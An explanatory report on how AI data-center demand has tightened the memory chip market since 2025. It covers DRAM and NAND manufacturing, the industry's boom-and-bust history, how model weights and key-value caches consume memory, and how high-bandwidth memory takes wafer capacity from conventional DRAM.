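# How AI data centers affect the markets for memory chips and consumer hardware

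## How memory chips are made and sold, and why their prices swing

Memory chips hold the data that computers, phones and servers work on, and they have been in short supply since late 2025. Companies building AI data centers buy so much memory that chip makers cannot also meet everyone else's demand. Phone and PC makers, who need chips from the same factories, pay far more for them than they did a year ago.

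DRAM is the fast working memory in nearly every computer. The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce estimated that DRAM makers' combined revenue was $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (*Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025) and $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). Most of the increase came from higher prices. The contract price of a single 16-gigabit chip of the common DDR5 type rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Higher prices also raise costs for cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run very large data centers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) put memory at 47% of the largest providers' capital spending for the year.

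Past shortages of memory chips ended in gluts, in which prices fell by about half. This happened because of how the chips are made and how few companies own the factories.

### Kinds of memory

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) stores each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the capacitor to a tiny bucket of electricity. To read a cell, the chip switches on the transistor, which lets the charge flow onto a long shared wire called the bitline. A sensor at the end of the wire, the sense amplifier, detects the slight change in voltage and writes the bit back. Because the capacitors leak, the chip has to recharge them many times a second, and it loses its data when the power goes off.

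Manufacturers sell DRAM in several forms. DDR5 is the ordinary type for personal computers and servers, and LPDDR is a low-power version for phones, laptops and some AI servers. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of DRAM dies (a die is one chip's worth of silicon) that sits beside an AI processor and exchanges data with it over far more wires than an ordinary memory module uses. The industry calls all DRAM except HBM conventional DRAM.

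NAND flash cells trap charge behind an insulating layer, where it stays for years without power, so NAND is used in solid-state drives and phone storage. It is much slower than DRAM. The shortage has reached NAND as well. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, an estimate from the firm Counterpoint Research, put NAND revenue in the third quarter of 2026 about 400% above a year earlier, though the number of bits sold rose only 14%. DRAM and NAND together account for 99% of spending on memory chips, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026), which forecast a total of $706 billion for 2026.

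### Where more memory comes from

Chip factories, or fabs, work on wafers, which for modern memory are silicon discs 300 millimeters across. A fab builds many copies of a chip on each wafer over a period of months and then cuts the wafer into dies. The amount of memory that reaches the market, the bit supply, is therefore a simple product:

bits per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × share of dies that work × bits per die

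Yield is the share of dies that work. A maker that wants to sell more bits can process more wafers or get more bits out of each one.

Producing more wafers usually requires a new factory. It takes billions of dollars and several years to build and equip the factory, then gradually raise yields until it produces in volume.

Memory makers get more bits from each wafer by moving an existing factory to a newer process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with smaller cells. Recent DRAM nodes include 1a, 1b and 1c. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung's 1c node gives about 70% more bits per wafer than its 1a node at equal yields, but the newer node's yield is lower at first. By that estimate, a factory converted from 1a to 1c makes more memory per wafer only once its 1c yield passes 1/1.7, or about 59%, of its old 1a yield. Until then it makes less than before, and it also loses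 production while engineers swap the machines.

Shrinking used to do most of the work. For much of DRAM's history density doubled about every 18 months, which compounds to roughly a hundredfold in ten years. Over the past decade, by Patel and colleagues' estimate, it has only about doubled, which comes to some 7% a year. (The figure must be rough, since the 70% gain from 1a to 1c would use up most of that doubling by itself.)

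The capacitor is a large part of why memory cells are hard to shrink. Its charge has to shift the voltage of the whole bitline by enough for the sense amplifier to tell the signal from noise, so it cannot just be scaled down with the rest of the cell. As the space for each cell shrank, engineers made the capacitor taller. It is now close to 100 times as tall as it is wide and holds only tens of thousands of electrons. The signal is so faint that small variations in manufacturing or temperature can cause errors, and each further shrink makes the cell harder to read and the manufacturing process more expensive.

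When DRAM density was doubling every year and a half, falling costs lowered prices in good markets and bad. That effect is now weak, so the price of DRAM depends much more on how many wafers the industry can process and how many buyers want the chips.

### The makers

DRAM is close to a commodity. Chips from different makers follow the same published standards, and a buyer can often replace one company's with another's, so for decades the makers competed on cost per bit. A company that was late to a new manufacturing node had higher costs and weaker sales, which left it short of cash for the next one. Many went bankrupt this way. Patel and colleagues count about 20 significant DRAM makers in the mid-1990s, a number in the mid-teens in the 2000s and early 2010s, and three or four today.

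Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States now dominate the DRAM market. Counterpoint estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and the Chinese company CXMT 9%, up from 5% a year before (reported in 박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). TrendForce's estimates for the three leaders are within a percentage point of these. Several smaller Taiwanese firms make older types of chip that the leaders are abandoning. The largest of these firms, Nanya, has about 2% of the market.

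NAND is a little less concentrated, with six large makers. By Choi's figures, Samsung led in the third quarter of 2026 with 28% of revenue, and SK hynix followed with 19%. Japan's Kioxia had 15%. China's YMTC shipped 16% of bits but earned only 13% of revenue, because it sells little to server makers, who pay the highest prices.

### Contract and spot prices

Most memory is sold at contract prices, which large buyers such as phone makers, PC brands and cloud providers negotiate with the chip makers, usually once a quarter. Forecasts are therefore made by quarter. Evertiq reported that TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026. Distributors, brokers and the companies that assemble memory modules trade smaller lots with one another daily at the spot price. Because trading volume in this market is low, a modest change in supply can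 move the spot price sharply within days, while a contract price stays fixed until the next negotiation.

Analysts also quote an average selling price, which is revenue divided by bits sold and can be far from spot or contract prices. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip at $48 costs $3 per gigabit. TechRadar reported that Counterpoint's average for all DRAM sold in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.90 per gigabit. The average includes cheaper kinds of chip and sales under multi-year agreements that cap the price. Such agreements are spreading among large buyers, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, and they reduce how much memory these companies buy on the spot market.

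### How a shortage becomes a glut

A new kind of device or service can raise demand for memory within months, but a new factory takes years to build. Makers can sell from stock for a while. Once the stock runs low, prices rise until enough buyers drop out. Buyers who fear running short make the shortage worse by ordering early or placing the same order with two or three suppliers, so makers see more demand than there is.

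When prices are high, memory makers spend their profits on new factories. They all see the same prices, so they tend to build at the same time, without knowing what demand will be when the plants open. Meanwhile, engineers raise yields and move existing lines to new nodes, which adds to the supply of memory.

Demand has often slackened by the time the new capacity arrives, but makers mostly keep producing because of sunk costs. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a factory's building and machines cost 20 cents for every gigabit it will ever produce, and that wages, power and materials add another 10. At a price of 25 cents, the maker loses 5 cents on each gigabit. But it has already spent the 20 cents, so it recovers 15 of them if it keeps running and nothing if it stops. Every competitor faces the same choice, so they all keep running, and the price can fall most of the way to 10 cents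 before anyone has a good reason to stop. Makers also keep moving to new nodes, so the supply of bits can go on growing well into a slump.

Makers eventually cut production. Patel and colleagues estimate that they use about 95% of their capacity in a strong boom and as little as 50% in a bad slump. A half-idle factory still has the same fixed costs, so losses grow quickly. The weakest companies leave the market and the rest stop adding capacity, so the industry has too little when demand recovers.

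The memory business has earned surprisingly little over a whole cycle. TechInsights expected Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to generate roughly $300 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after investment) from DRAM in 2026, about 65% more than in the previous ten years combined. That implies they generated only about $180 billion over that decade, which included two booms.

Earlier booms peaked and turned within a year or two. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of the memory market, argue that the current one will be bigger and last longer. People inside a boom have often found reasons why it would not end like the others. But DRAM density is now improving more slowly, which is a real difference. In the 1990s, better process nodes and yields helped flood the market within about two years, and today's makers get much less from such improvements.

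### Booms and slumps since 1993

Microsoft Windows caused the memory boom of 1993. Graphical programs needed far more memory than the text-based programs before them, and the DRAM in an average PC rose from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8 megabytes while PC sales were also growing fast. Chipmakers had added little capacity after a long slump in the late 1980s. Demand exceeded supply through 1993 and 1994 even with most factories at full output, and the leading suppliers' gross margins, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose well above 50%.

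Japanese makers and their newer Korean rivals responded to the shortage by building more fabs. Capital spending across the chip industry at one point exceeded 30% of the value of its production, and companies announced about 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996 alone. Over those two years, the shortage turned into a glut. Prices fell by more than 60%, and some makers left the business.

The upswing that began in the second half of 2009 was shorter. Smartphones were spreading, and the first big cloud companies were putting tens of gigabytes of DRAM in each server, up from fewer than ten. Supply was tight because makers had slashed investment after the financial crisis. Even so, Patel and colleagues report that the contract price of one DDR3 product fell 46%, from about $46.50 in the first half of 2010 to about $25 by November. (They label it a 2-gigabit part, but the price looks more like that of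 a 2-gigabyte module.) They blame the short boom partly on phone memory. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, had standardized LPDDR2 in 2009, which left makers with little to set their chips apart, and phone companies were sensitive to price.

Servers drove the boom of 2017 and 2018 as well. Counterpoint's price tracker puts the peak at about $1 per gigabit for server modules, according to TechRadar, and memory makers' profits reached records in the second half of 2018. Then new capacity arrived as cloud companies slowed their buying and customers used up existing stock, and prices fell through 2019. By January 2026, Counterpoint judged that the price surge in the current shortage had passed the 2018 peak, according to SemiMedia's *Memory supercycle surpasses 2018 peak as AI demand tightens supply* (2026).

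During the pandemic, lockdowns led people to buy computers for working and studying at home, and cloud companies bought servers to keep up with the added use. Labor shortages and late equipment deliveries kept chipmakers from adding output quickly. Some customers panicked and placed years' worth of orders, often with several suppliers, so makers could no longer tell how much of the demand was real. Prices peaked in 2021. With the losses of 2018–19 still fresh, makers mostly upgraded existing factories instead of building new ones. That kept supply growth low, since each new node now adds fewer extra bits for the money.

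The memory market slumped in 2022 and 2023, after households had bought their new PCs and while device makers and cloud companies had excess stock. Micron announced in November 2022 that it would start about 20% fewer wafers, and SK hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Samsung, which had a reputation for maintaining production through slumps while its rivals cut back, did not reduce output until April 2023. The cuts helped to steady prices. They would hardly have been possible with twenty makers instead of three, since any company that cut output would have lost sales to the rest.

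They also left the industry with little spare capacity, because a factory that companies did not start building in 2023 could not be producing in volume by 2025. When AI companies' orders surged, makers had to rely mainly on their stocks, which were almost gone by November 2025, according to TrendForce. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reported that suppliers' inventories were at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026.

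## Why AI servers use so much memory

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A server has to hold all of them in memory while the model runs, along with a working record of every conversation in progress. The server reads through both each time it produces another piece of a word, so its memory has to be fast as well as large.

### Weights and the key-value cache

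Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, they take up 140 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a dozen high-end phones have in total.

The record of the conversation is called the key-value cache. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In every layer it computes two lists of numbers for the token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares the latest token with the keys of all the earlier ones to determine which are relevant, and mixes in their values. Earlier keys and values never change, so the server saves them instead of recomputing them at every step.

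Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review of the chips that run these models, give a formula for the size of the cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Each layer of the model runs several comparisons side by side, called heads. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head stores one key and one value per token. Each key or value is 128 numbers long, at two bytes per number, so a token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. A token is roughly four characters of English, so the cache is about 80,000 times bigger than the text it represents.

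The cache grows with every token that the user or the model adds. It reaches 43 gigabytes at 131,072 tokens, which is the length of a long novel and the most that the later 3.1 version of this model accepts. All users of a server can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, and the caches for four conversations of that length take up more memory than the weights.

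Training a model takes even more memory, usually several times the space of its weights, because the software also stores the latest correction and two running averages of past corrections for each weight.

### How bandwidth limits speed

A server answers a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and builds the cache, which mostly tests how fast the chip can do arithmetic. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For a model like Llama 3 70B, the processor has to read every weight and the whole cache from memory for each new token, which sets a ceiling:

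tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU for data centers, reads 19.2 terabytes per second from its memory, according to Nvidia. For one full-length conversation, it must read 140 + 43 = 183 gigabytes per token, so it can generate at most about 105 tokens per second. A desktop PC with two channels of DDR5 reads about 90 gigabytes per second, so it would need about two seconds per token, even if the model fit in its memory.

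The arithmetic for each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion operations in all. Rubin can do 4 quadrillion a second at this precision, enough for about 28,000 tokens. But its memory can deliver the weights only 137 times a second, even with an empty cache, so a chip serving a single user would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

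Operators get around part of this by batching, which means generating the next token for many conversations in the same pass. The processor reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it still has to read every conversation's cache. For *n* conversations the ceiling becomes:

total tokens per second ≤ n × bandwidth ÷ (weights + n × cache per conversation)

A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. Loading the model's weights leaves 148, enough for three full-length conversations, which together can generate at most about 214 tokens per second. If the conversations are 8,192 tokens long, each cache takes only 2.7 gigabytes, so 55 fit and the maximum rises to about 3,700 tokens per second. The GPU can serve 18 times as many people when conversations are short. Each user gets roughly 70 tokens per second either way, because the chip reads through a nearly full memory once per step.

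Batching lets multiple requests share each read of the model's weights, but each request's cache must still be read separately. This is why long conversations are so expensive to serve, and why a provider that serves them runs out of memory before computing power.

These ceilings apply to one processor running a plain model. Large services split a model across many processors. Many newer models also use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion for any one token. This reduces the amount of data read from memory, at least for small batches (in a large batch, different tokens need different experts). It doesn't reduce the amount of memory needed, because all the experts have to stay loaded.

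### The tiers of memory in a server

No single kind of memory is fast, large and cheap, so AI servers use several kinds. Nvidia's main product in late 2026 is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator. It holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software.

The fastest tier is SRAM, a small amount of memory built into the processor itself. Google's TPU 8i, an accelerator for running models, has 384 megabytes of it, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. That would hold the cache for about 1,200 tokens in the Llama example.

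Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, and the rack has 20.7 terabytes in total. This memory holds the model's weights and the active conversations.

The CPUs have their own memory. In Nvidia's racks it is LPDDR5X, the kind phones use, while most other servers use DDR5 modules. A rack can hold up to 1.5 terabytes per CPU, or 54 terabytes in total, which is more than two and a half times its HBM. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports a 2.5-fold increase in LPDDR5X over the previous generation. This memory is much slower than HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives its bandwidth as 1.2 terabytes per second per CPU, a sixteenth of what one GPU gets from its HBM.

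Solid-state drives, made of NAND flash, are the largest and slowest tier. A server drive can hold more than 100 terabytes, but a fast PCIe 5.0 drive reads only about 14 gigabytes per second.

The lower tiers are useful because conversations pause. While a user reads an answer, the server can move the conversation's cache out of HBM and bring it back later. Fetching a 43-gigabyte cache takes at least 36 milliseconds from the CPU's memory and about three seconds from one drive. Discarding the cache and processing the whole text again would take a Rubin GPU at least 4.6 seconds of its full arithmetic capacity at the same precision. Even a slow drive can therefore be worth using, and the GPU can serve someone else during the transfer. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an independent technical review, names this kind of offloading as the main benefit of the rack's faster link between CPU and GPU. In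 January 2026 Nvidia announced a storage system built for this purpose, citing AI agents whose working text runs to millions of tokens. At a million tokens, the cache in the Llama example would be 328 gigabytes, more than all the HBM on a Rubin GPU.

The middle tier competes most directly with phones. A fully equipped rack has as much LPDDR5X as 4,500 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Nvidia said on December 1, 2026 that it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). If every rack were fully equipped, 1,000 racks a month would use as much LPDDR5X as 4.5 million such phones, in addition to 576,000 stacks of HBM.

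### HBM per accelerator

The amount of HBM on each accelerator more than tripled between 2022 and 2025.

| Accelerator | Shipping from | HBM capacity | HBM type | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | HBM3 | 3.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | HBM3E | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 2024 | 192 GB | HBM3E | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2025 | 288 GB | HBM3E | 8 TB/s |
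| Google TPU 8t (training) | 2026 | 216 GB | HBM3E | 6.5 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8i (running models) | 2026 | 288 GB | HBM3E | 8.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 288 GB | HBM4 | 19.2 TB/s |

According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, Google gave its chip for running models more and faster memory than its chip for training them. This is consistent with the memory demands of decoding.

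TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) reported that memory capacity rose from 192 gigabytes on Nvidia's Blackwell chip to 288 gigabytes on Blackwell Ultra. Bandwidth stayed at 8 terabytes per second, so a Blackwell Ultra chip can read its full memory 28 times a second, compared with 42 for the H100. Rubin has no more capacity than Blackwell Ultra but 2.4 times the bandwidth, so it can read its full memory 67 times a second.

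One stack of HBM4 has 2,048 data wires, against 64 for an ordinary DDR5 module. Rubin's eight stacks have 16,384 wires, and each wire must carry about 9.4 gigabits per second for the chip to reach 19.2 terabytes per second. That is faster than the 8 gigabits per second in the HBM4 standard, but Nvidia had hoped for more. It first presented Rubin with 13 terabytes per second, then raised the figure to 20.5 in September 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. In January 2026 Nvidia raised it again to 22.2, which put Rubin ahead of a competing AMD chip, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) reported. Nvidia later quietly lowered the figure in its specifications to 19.2. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) dates the edits to September, and Amir (2026) covered them in October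 in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Because bandwidth limits decoding speed, the maximum decoding speed also fell by 13%, though the advertised computing power didn't change.

The shortage may now be reducing the memory capacity of GPUs as well. Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, with a terabyte of HBM per GPU. In August 2026 Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, reported that the company was testing versions with much less because HBM was so scarce. A month later Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reported a move from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of 8. Both are trade press reports about an unreleased product, so the design may change again. The move would make sense because a stack has the same number of data wires whether it holds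 8 dies or 12, so the shorter stack can be as fast while using a third less DRAM. Buyers would, however, have less room for long conversations.

### Agents and ordinary server memory

AI servers need ordinary memory as well as HBM, and AI agents add to that need. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using other software along the way. A coding agent, for instance, opens files, edits them, runs tests, reads the errors and tries again. The model runs on the accelerator, but the file edits, tests and web browser run on CPUs, usually inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that keeps the agent's mistakes from affecting other systems. Each sandbox needs ordinary memory for as long as the agent is working.

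TechInsights reported in its update for the second quarter of 2026 that server designs were moving from about one CPU for every four GPUs towards one for one, which was raising demand for DDR5 and LPDDR5. If each CPU had the maximum 1.5 terabytes of memory that Nvidia allows, 72 GPUs would come with 27 terabytes of CPU memory at one CPU to four GPUs. The Vera Rubin rack, at one to two, would have 54 terabytes, and at one to one it would have 108, five times the HBM in the rack. These are upper limits, because few buyers will fill every slot at current prices.

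Nvidia also sells a rack with no GPUs. The company says the rack has 256 CPUs and can run more than 22,500 sandboxes at once, for running agents' tools and checking their work. Each CPU has 88 cores, which is one sandbox per core. With 1.5 terabytes of memory per CPU, each sandbox would get about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the 16 gigabytes in a typical laptop.

Agents also increase demand for the other tiers of memory. Every file they read and every error message they receive goes into the conversation, so their caches get long. While an agent waits for a test to finish, its cache sits unused, and the server must keep it in HBM or move it to a lower tier. Nvidia, which sells AI hardware, says that agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as earlier AI applications. Even a smaller increase would add to the demand for memory at every tier.

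Device makers buy from the same factories, so a shift towards CPUs affects them even if accelerators get no more HBM than they have now.

### Methods that save memory

Engineers have been finding ways to use less memory for years, and much of this work concerns the cache. In the original design of these models, each attention head had its own keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. Patel and Singh note that this technique, grouped-query attention, is now the default in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with a method that stores a compressed summary of the keys and values, which makes the cache roughly a tenth of its size in the original design. Several methods also compress the weights, storing them in three or four bits instead of 16 with little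 loss of accuracy.

Chip designers have tried to use less HBM. Prefill needs less bandwidth than decode, so in September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a prefill chip with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory used in gaming graphics cards. SemiAnalysis estimated that this would cut the cost per gigabyte by more than half. A year later, Schilling reported in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* that Nvidia now planned to release the chip in early 2027 with HBM4 instead. Another approach is to replace HBM by keeping the model in SRAM. Nvidia's Groq 3 chip does this, but Tom's Hardware reports that it has only about 500 megabytes of SRAM, so Llama 3 70B would need about 280 chips at two bytes per weight.

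The method that got the most attention was TurboQuant, which Google researchers described on the company's blog on March 24, 2026. It compresses the key-value cache by rounding the numbers in it. Each number normally takes 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. With 3 bits there are only 8, so the choice of those 8 levels matters a great deal. Choosing them is hard because a key or value often has a few very large numbers among many small ones, and levels that suit the large ones are too coarse for the rest.

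TurboQuant first applies a random rotation to each list of numbers. The rotation spreads large values evenly over all positions without changing the lengths of the lists or the results of comparing them. The rotated numbers follow nearly the same bell curve whatever the original data looked like, so one set of rounding levels, calculated in advance, suits every list. For 3 bits, *PolyKV* (2026), a later paper that uses the method, gives these levels as 0.245, 0.756, 1.344 and 2.152 standard deviations on either side of zero. Rounding this way makes the comparisons between tokens slightly wrong in a consistent direction, so a second step uses one bit per number on the leftover error to cancel the bias.

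*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri et al., 2025) proves that its method's squared rounding error is at most about 2.7 times the smallest that any method could achieve with the same number of bits. The paper also tests the method on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the model above, scored 50.06 with its full 16-bit cache, 50.06 with TurboQuant at 3.5 bits per number and 49.44 at 2.5 bits. An older method called KIVI scored 50.16 at 5 bits and 48.50 at 3. TurboQuant therefore saves a bit or two per number over earlier methods, a much smaller gain than the comparison with 16 bits suggests.

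Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) made larger claims in the blog announcement, *TurboQuant*, writing that the method shrank the cache at least sixfold with no loss of accuracy and computed one step of the model up to eight times faster. The eightfold speedup compares 4-bit numbers with 32-bit ones, which are twice the usual size. Going from 16 bits to 3 shrinks the cache by a factor of 5.3, in line with the paper's "exceeding 5×". The paper's cache tests used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, far smaller than those behind the big commercial services. *FibQuant* (May 2026) reports compressing the cache of GPT-2 small, a much smaller model from 2019, by a factor of 34, though with a visible loss of precision.

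The sixfold figure applies only to the cache. In the Llama example, storing the cache at 3.5 bits per number would shrink it from 43 gigabytes to 9.4 for a full-length conversation. The weights would still take 140 gigabytes, so the total for one conversation would fall by only 18%. The benefit is larger with batching, because one Rubin GPU could hold 15 such conversations instead of 3. That would raise its maximum output from 214 tokens per second to about 1,000, but its memory would be just as full as before.

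### Whether saving memory lowers demand

Investors took the announcement as bad news for memory makers. On March 26, 2026, Micron's shares fell 7.2%, SK hynix's more than 6% and Samsung's 4.7%, according to Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell*. A leading index of US-listed chip stocks lost 4.79% that day, as Financial News' *Will TurboQuant Burst the Semiconductor Bubble?* (2026) reported. The paper had been public since April 2025, so AI companies had already had 11 months to adopt the method. Google's announcement included no schedule for using it in products, according to TechInformed's *Google publishes TurboQuant to ease AI memory strain*.

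The shares recovered quickly. On April 1 Micron rose by nearly 12% at one point, though Financial News' *Memory stocks such as Micron surge* (2026) attributed this partly to hopes that a war involving Iran would end soon. By July 7 Micron traded at $933, nearly three times its March 30 closing price, even after a drop that morning (Seal, *Memory, Data Storage Stocks Slide in Tech Selloff*).

Demand for the chips also kept growing. In July, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) forecast that server DRAM contract prices would rise sharply in the third quarter and that AI-driven demand would grow faster than supply in 2027. This rules out a large fall in demand after TurboQuant, but it doesn't show whether the method raised demand, lowered it slightly or had no effect, because AI companies were adding servers quickly for other reasons and nobody outside them knows how many use the method.

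Several analysts argued in March that cheaper AI would lead to more memory sales in the long run. That requires use to grow by more than the saving. If each token needs a fifth of the memory, total demand rises only when people use more than five times as many tokens. Providers tend to use the savings to serve more text. KIVI, for example, reported batches up to four times larger and 2.35 to 3.47 times as many tokens per second, as TechInformed noted.

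The maximum size of the cache can grow even when each token needs less memory. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, needed about 4.7 megabytes of cache per token but accepted only 2,048 tokens, so its cache never grew beyond 10 gigabytes per conversation. Llama 3.1 70B needs about one-fourteenth as much memory per token, but it accepts 64 times as many tokens, so its cache can reach 43 gigabytes.

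## How high-bandwidth memory takes factory capacity from ordinary memory

HBM and conventional DRAM are made on the same production lines, so a manufacturer with no spare capacity can make more of one only by making less of the other. A wafer of HBM yields roughly a third as many bits as a wafer of DDR5, so in that case each extra gigabyte of HBM for an accelerator means about three fewer gigabytes of conventional DRAM.

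### How makers build a stack

An HBM stack has 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies on top of a base die, a chip that passes data between the stack and the processor. The memory cells work the same way as in DDR5, but the wiring is different. On an ordinary memory module, the dies lie side by side on a circuit board, each with its own connections. In a stack, a die can reach the processor only through the dies beneath it, so makers run vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, through the silicon.

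*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how high-bandwidth memory is made. Machines etch narrow holes into a DRAM wafer and fill them with metal to form vertical connections called vias. They fix the wafer to a temporary carrier, grind away its back until the ends of the vias show, and add tiny solder bumps to both faces. After the wafer is cut into dies, a bonding machine stacks them bump to bump. The vias are only about 40 micrometers apart, so the machine must place each die to within a few micrometers. The top die needs no vias because nothing sits above it.

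Grinding also keeps the stack short enough to sit beside the processor. The industry standard long limited a stack to 720 micrometers and now allows 775, the thickness of a single ordinary wafer before grinding. A 16-layer stack has to fit 17 dies and the joints between them into that height, which leaves an average of about 46 micrometers per die, including the joints. Dies this thin warp and break easily.

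A factory that makes DDR5 can't make HBM without new equipment. Patel and colleagues call the tools for making vias the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and the industry now measures HBM capacity by how many wafers a maker can put through those tools.

### Where the wafer area goes

Most of the lost area is on the DRAM dies. The vias take up room that would otherwise hold memory cells, and a taller stack needs more of them, partly because the cells need constant recharging and the power for this must pass through every layer. In its HBM3E dies, SK hynix used almost six times as many vias as before to deliver power evenly.

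Patel and colleagues compare two SK hynix chips from the same manufacturing generation. The ordinary DDR4 chip stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimeter and the HBM3 chip stores 0.16. A 16-gigabit die would therefore measure 54 square millimeters as DDR4 and 100 as HBM3. By area, a 300-millimeter wafer could hold about 1,300 of the DDR4 dies or 700 of the HBM3 dies, before losses at the edge or from defects.

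The base die also uses silicon, though not always from a memory maker's DRAM wafers. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its 4-nanometer logic lines, which also make processors for outside customers. The base dies took up an estimated 50–60% of that capacity in August, according to *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026). Every stack needs one base die however tall it is, so a short stack spreads the die's cost over fewer bits. For this reason, a TrendForce analyst told a Goldman Sachs webinar in October, 8-layer HBM4 would cost 5–10% more per bit than 12-layer (许, 2026, *高盛存储专家会*). The shorter stacks that Nvidia is reportedly considering for Rubin Ultra would therefore save DRAM but cost more per gigabyte.

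The remaining loss comes from yield. A stack works only if all of its dies and joints work, so one bad joint can waste a dozen good dies. If each joint succeeds 99% of the time, a stack with 12 DRAM dies on a base die succeeds 0.99¹² of the time, or 89%. With 8 DRAM dies the figure is 92%, and with 16 it is 85%. At 97% per joint, the figures for 8, 12 and 16 DRAM dies fall to 78%, 69% and 61%. Real stacks do a little worse because slight tilts that are harmless in one layer add up over many.

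Patel and colleagues nevertheless think that makers lose more earlier, when they produce the dies. An HBM die has to run at full speed on power that arrives through other dies, in a stack that traps heat. All three makers get lower yields from HBM than from their ordinary memory, and Samsung's were the lowest in August 2025.

### The trade ratio

These losses combine into a single number that the industry calls the trade ratio, the wafer area needed for a bit of HBM divided by the area needed for a bit of conventional DRAM:

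trade ratio = (conventional bits per mm² ÷ HBM bits per mm²) × (conventional yield ÷ HBM yield)

For the SK hynix chips, the first factor is 0.296 ÷ 0.16, or 1.85. The second factor depends on yields. TrendForce put HBM3E yields at 40–60% in 2024, in an analysis that TechPowerUp reprinted. If we assume a 90% yield for ordinary DRAM, HBM would need 1.5 to 2.25 times as many dies for each good one, and the trade ratio would be 2.8 to 4.2. Yields have improved since then, which should have moved the ratio towards the lower end.

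Sumit Sadana, an executive vice president at Micron, said that making 100 bits of HBM3E means giving up about 300 bits of ordinary DDR memory, TrendForce reported in August 2026. In a talk at the Hot Chips conference the same month, Micron attributed the threefold difference to a combination of chip design, packaging and manufacturing complexity, according to ServeTheHome. A high ratio helps Micron justify a high price for HBM, but outside estimates are similar or higher. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* gives a range of roughly three to four. Taiwan's Commercial Times used ratios of four for HBM and 1.7 for GDDR7 graphics memory, according to TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025).

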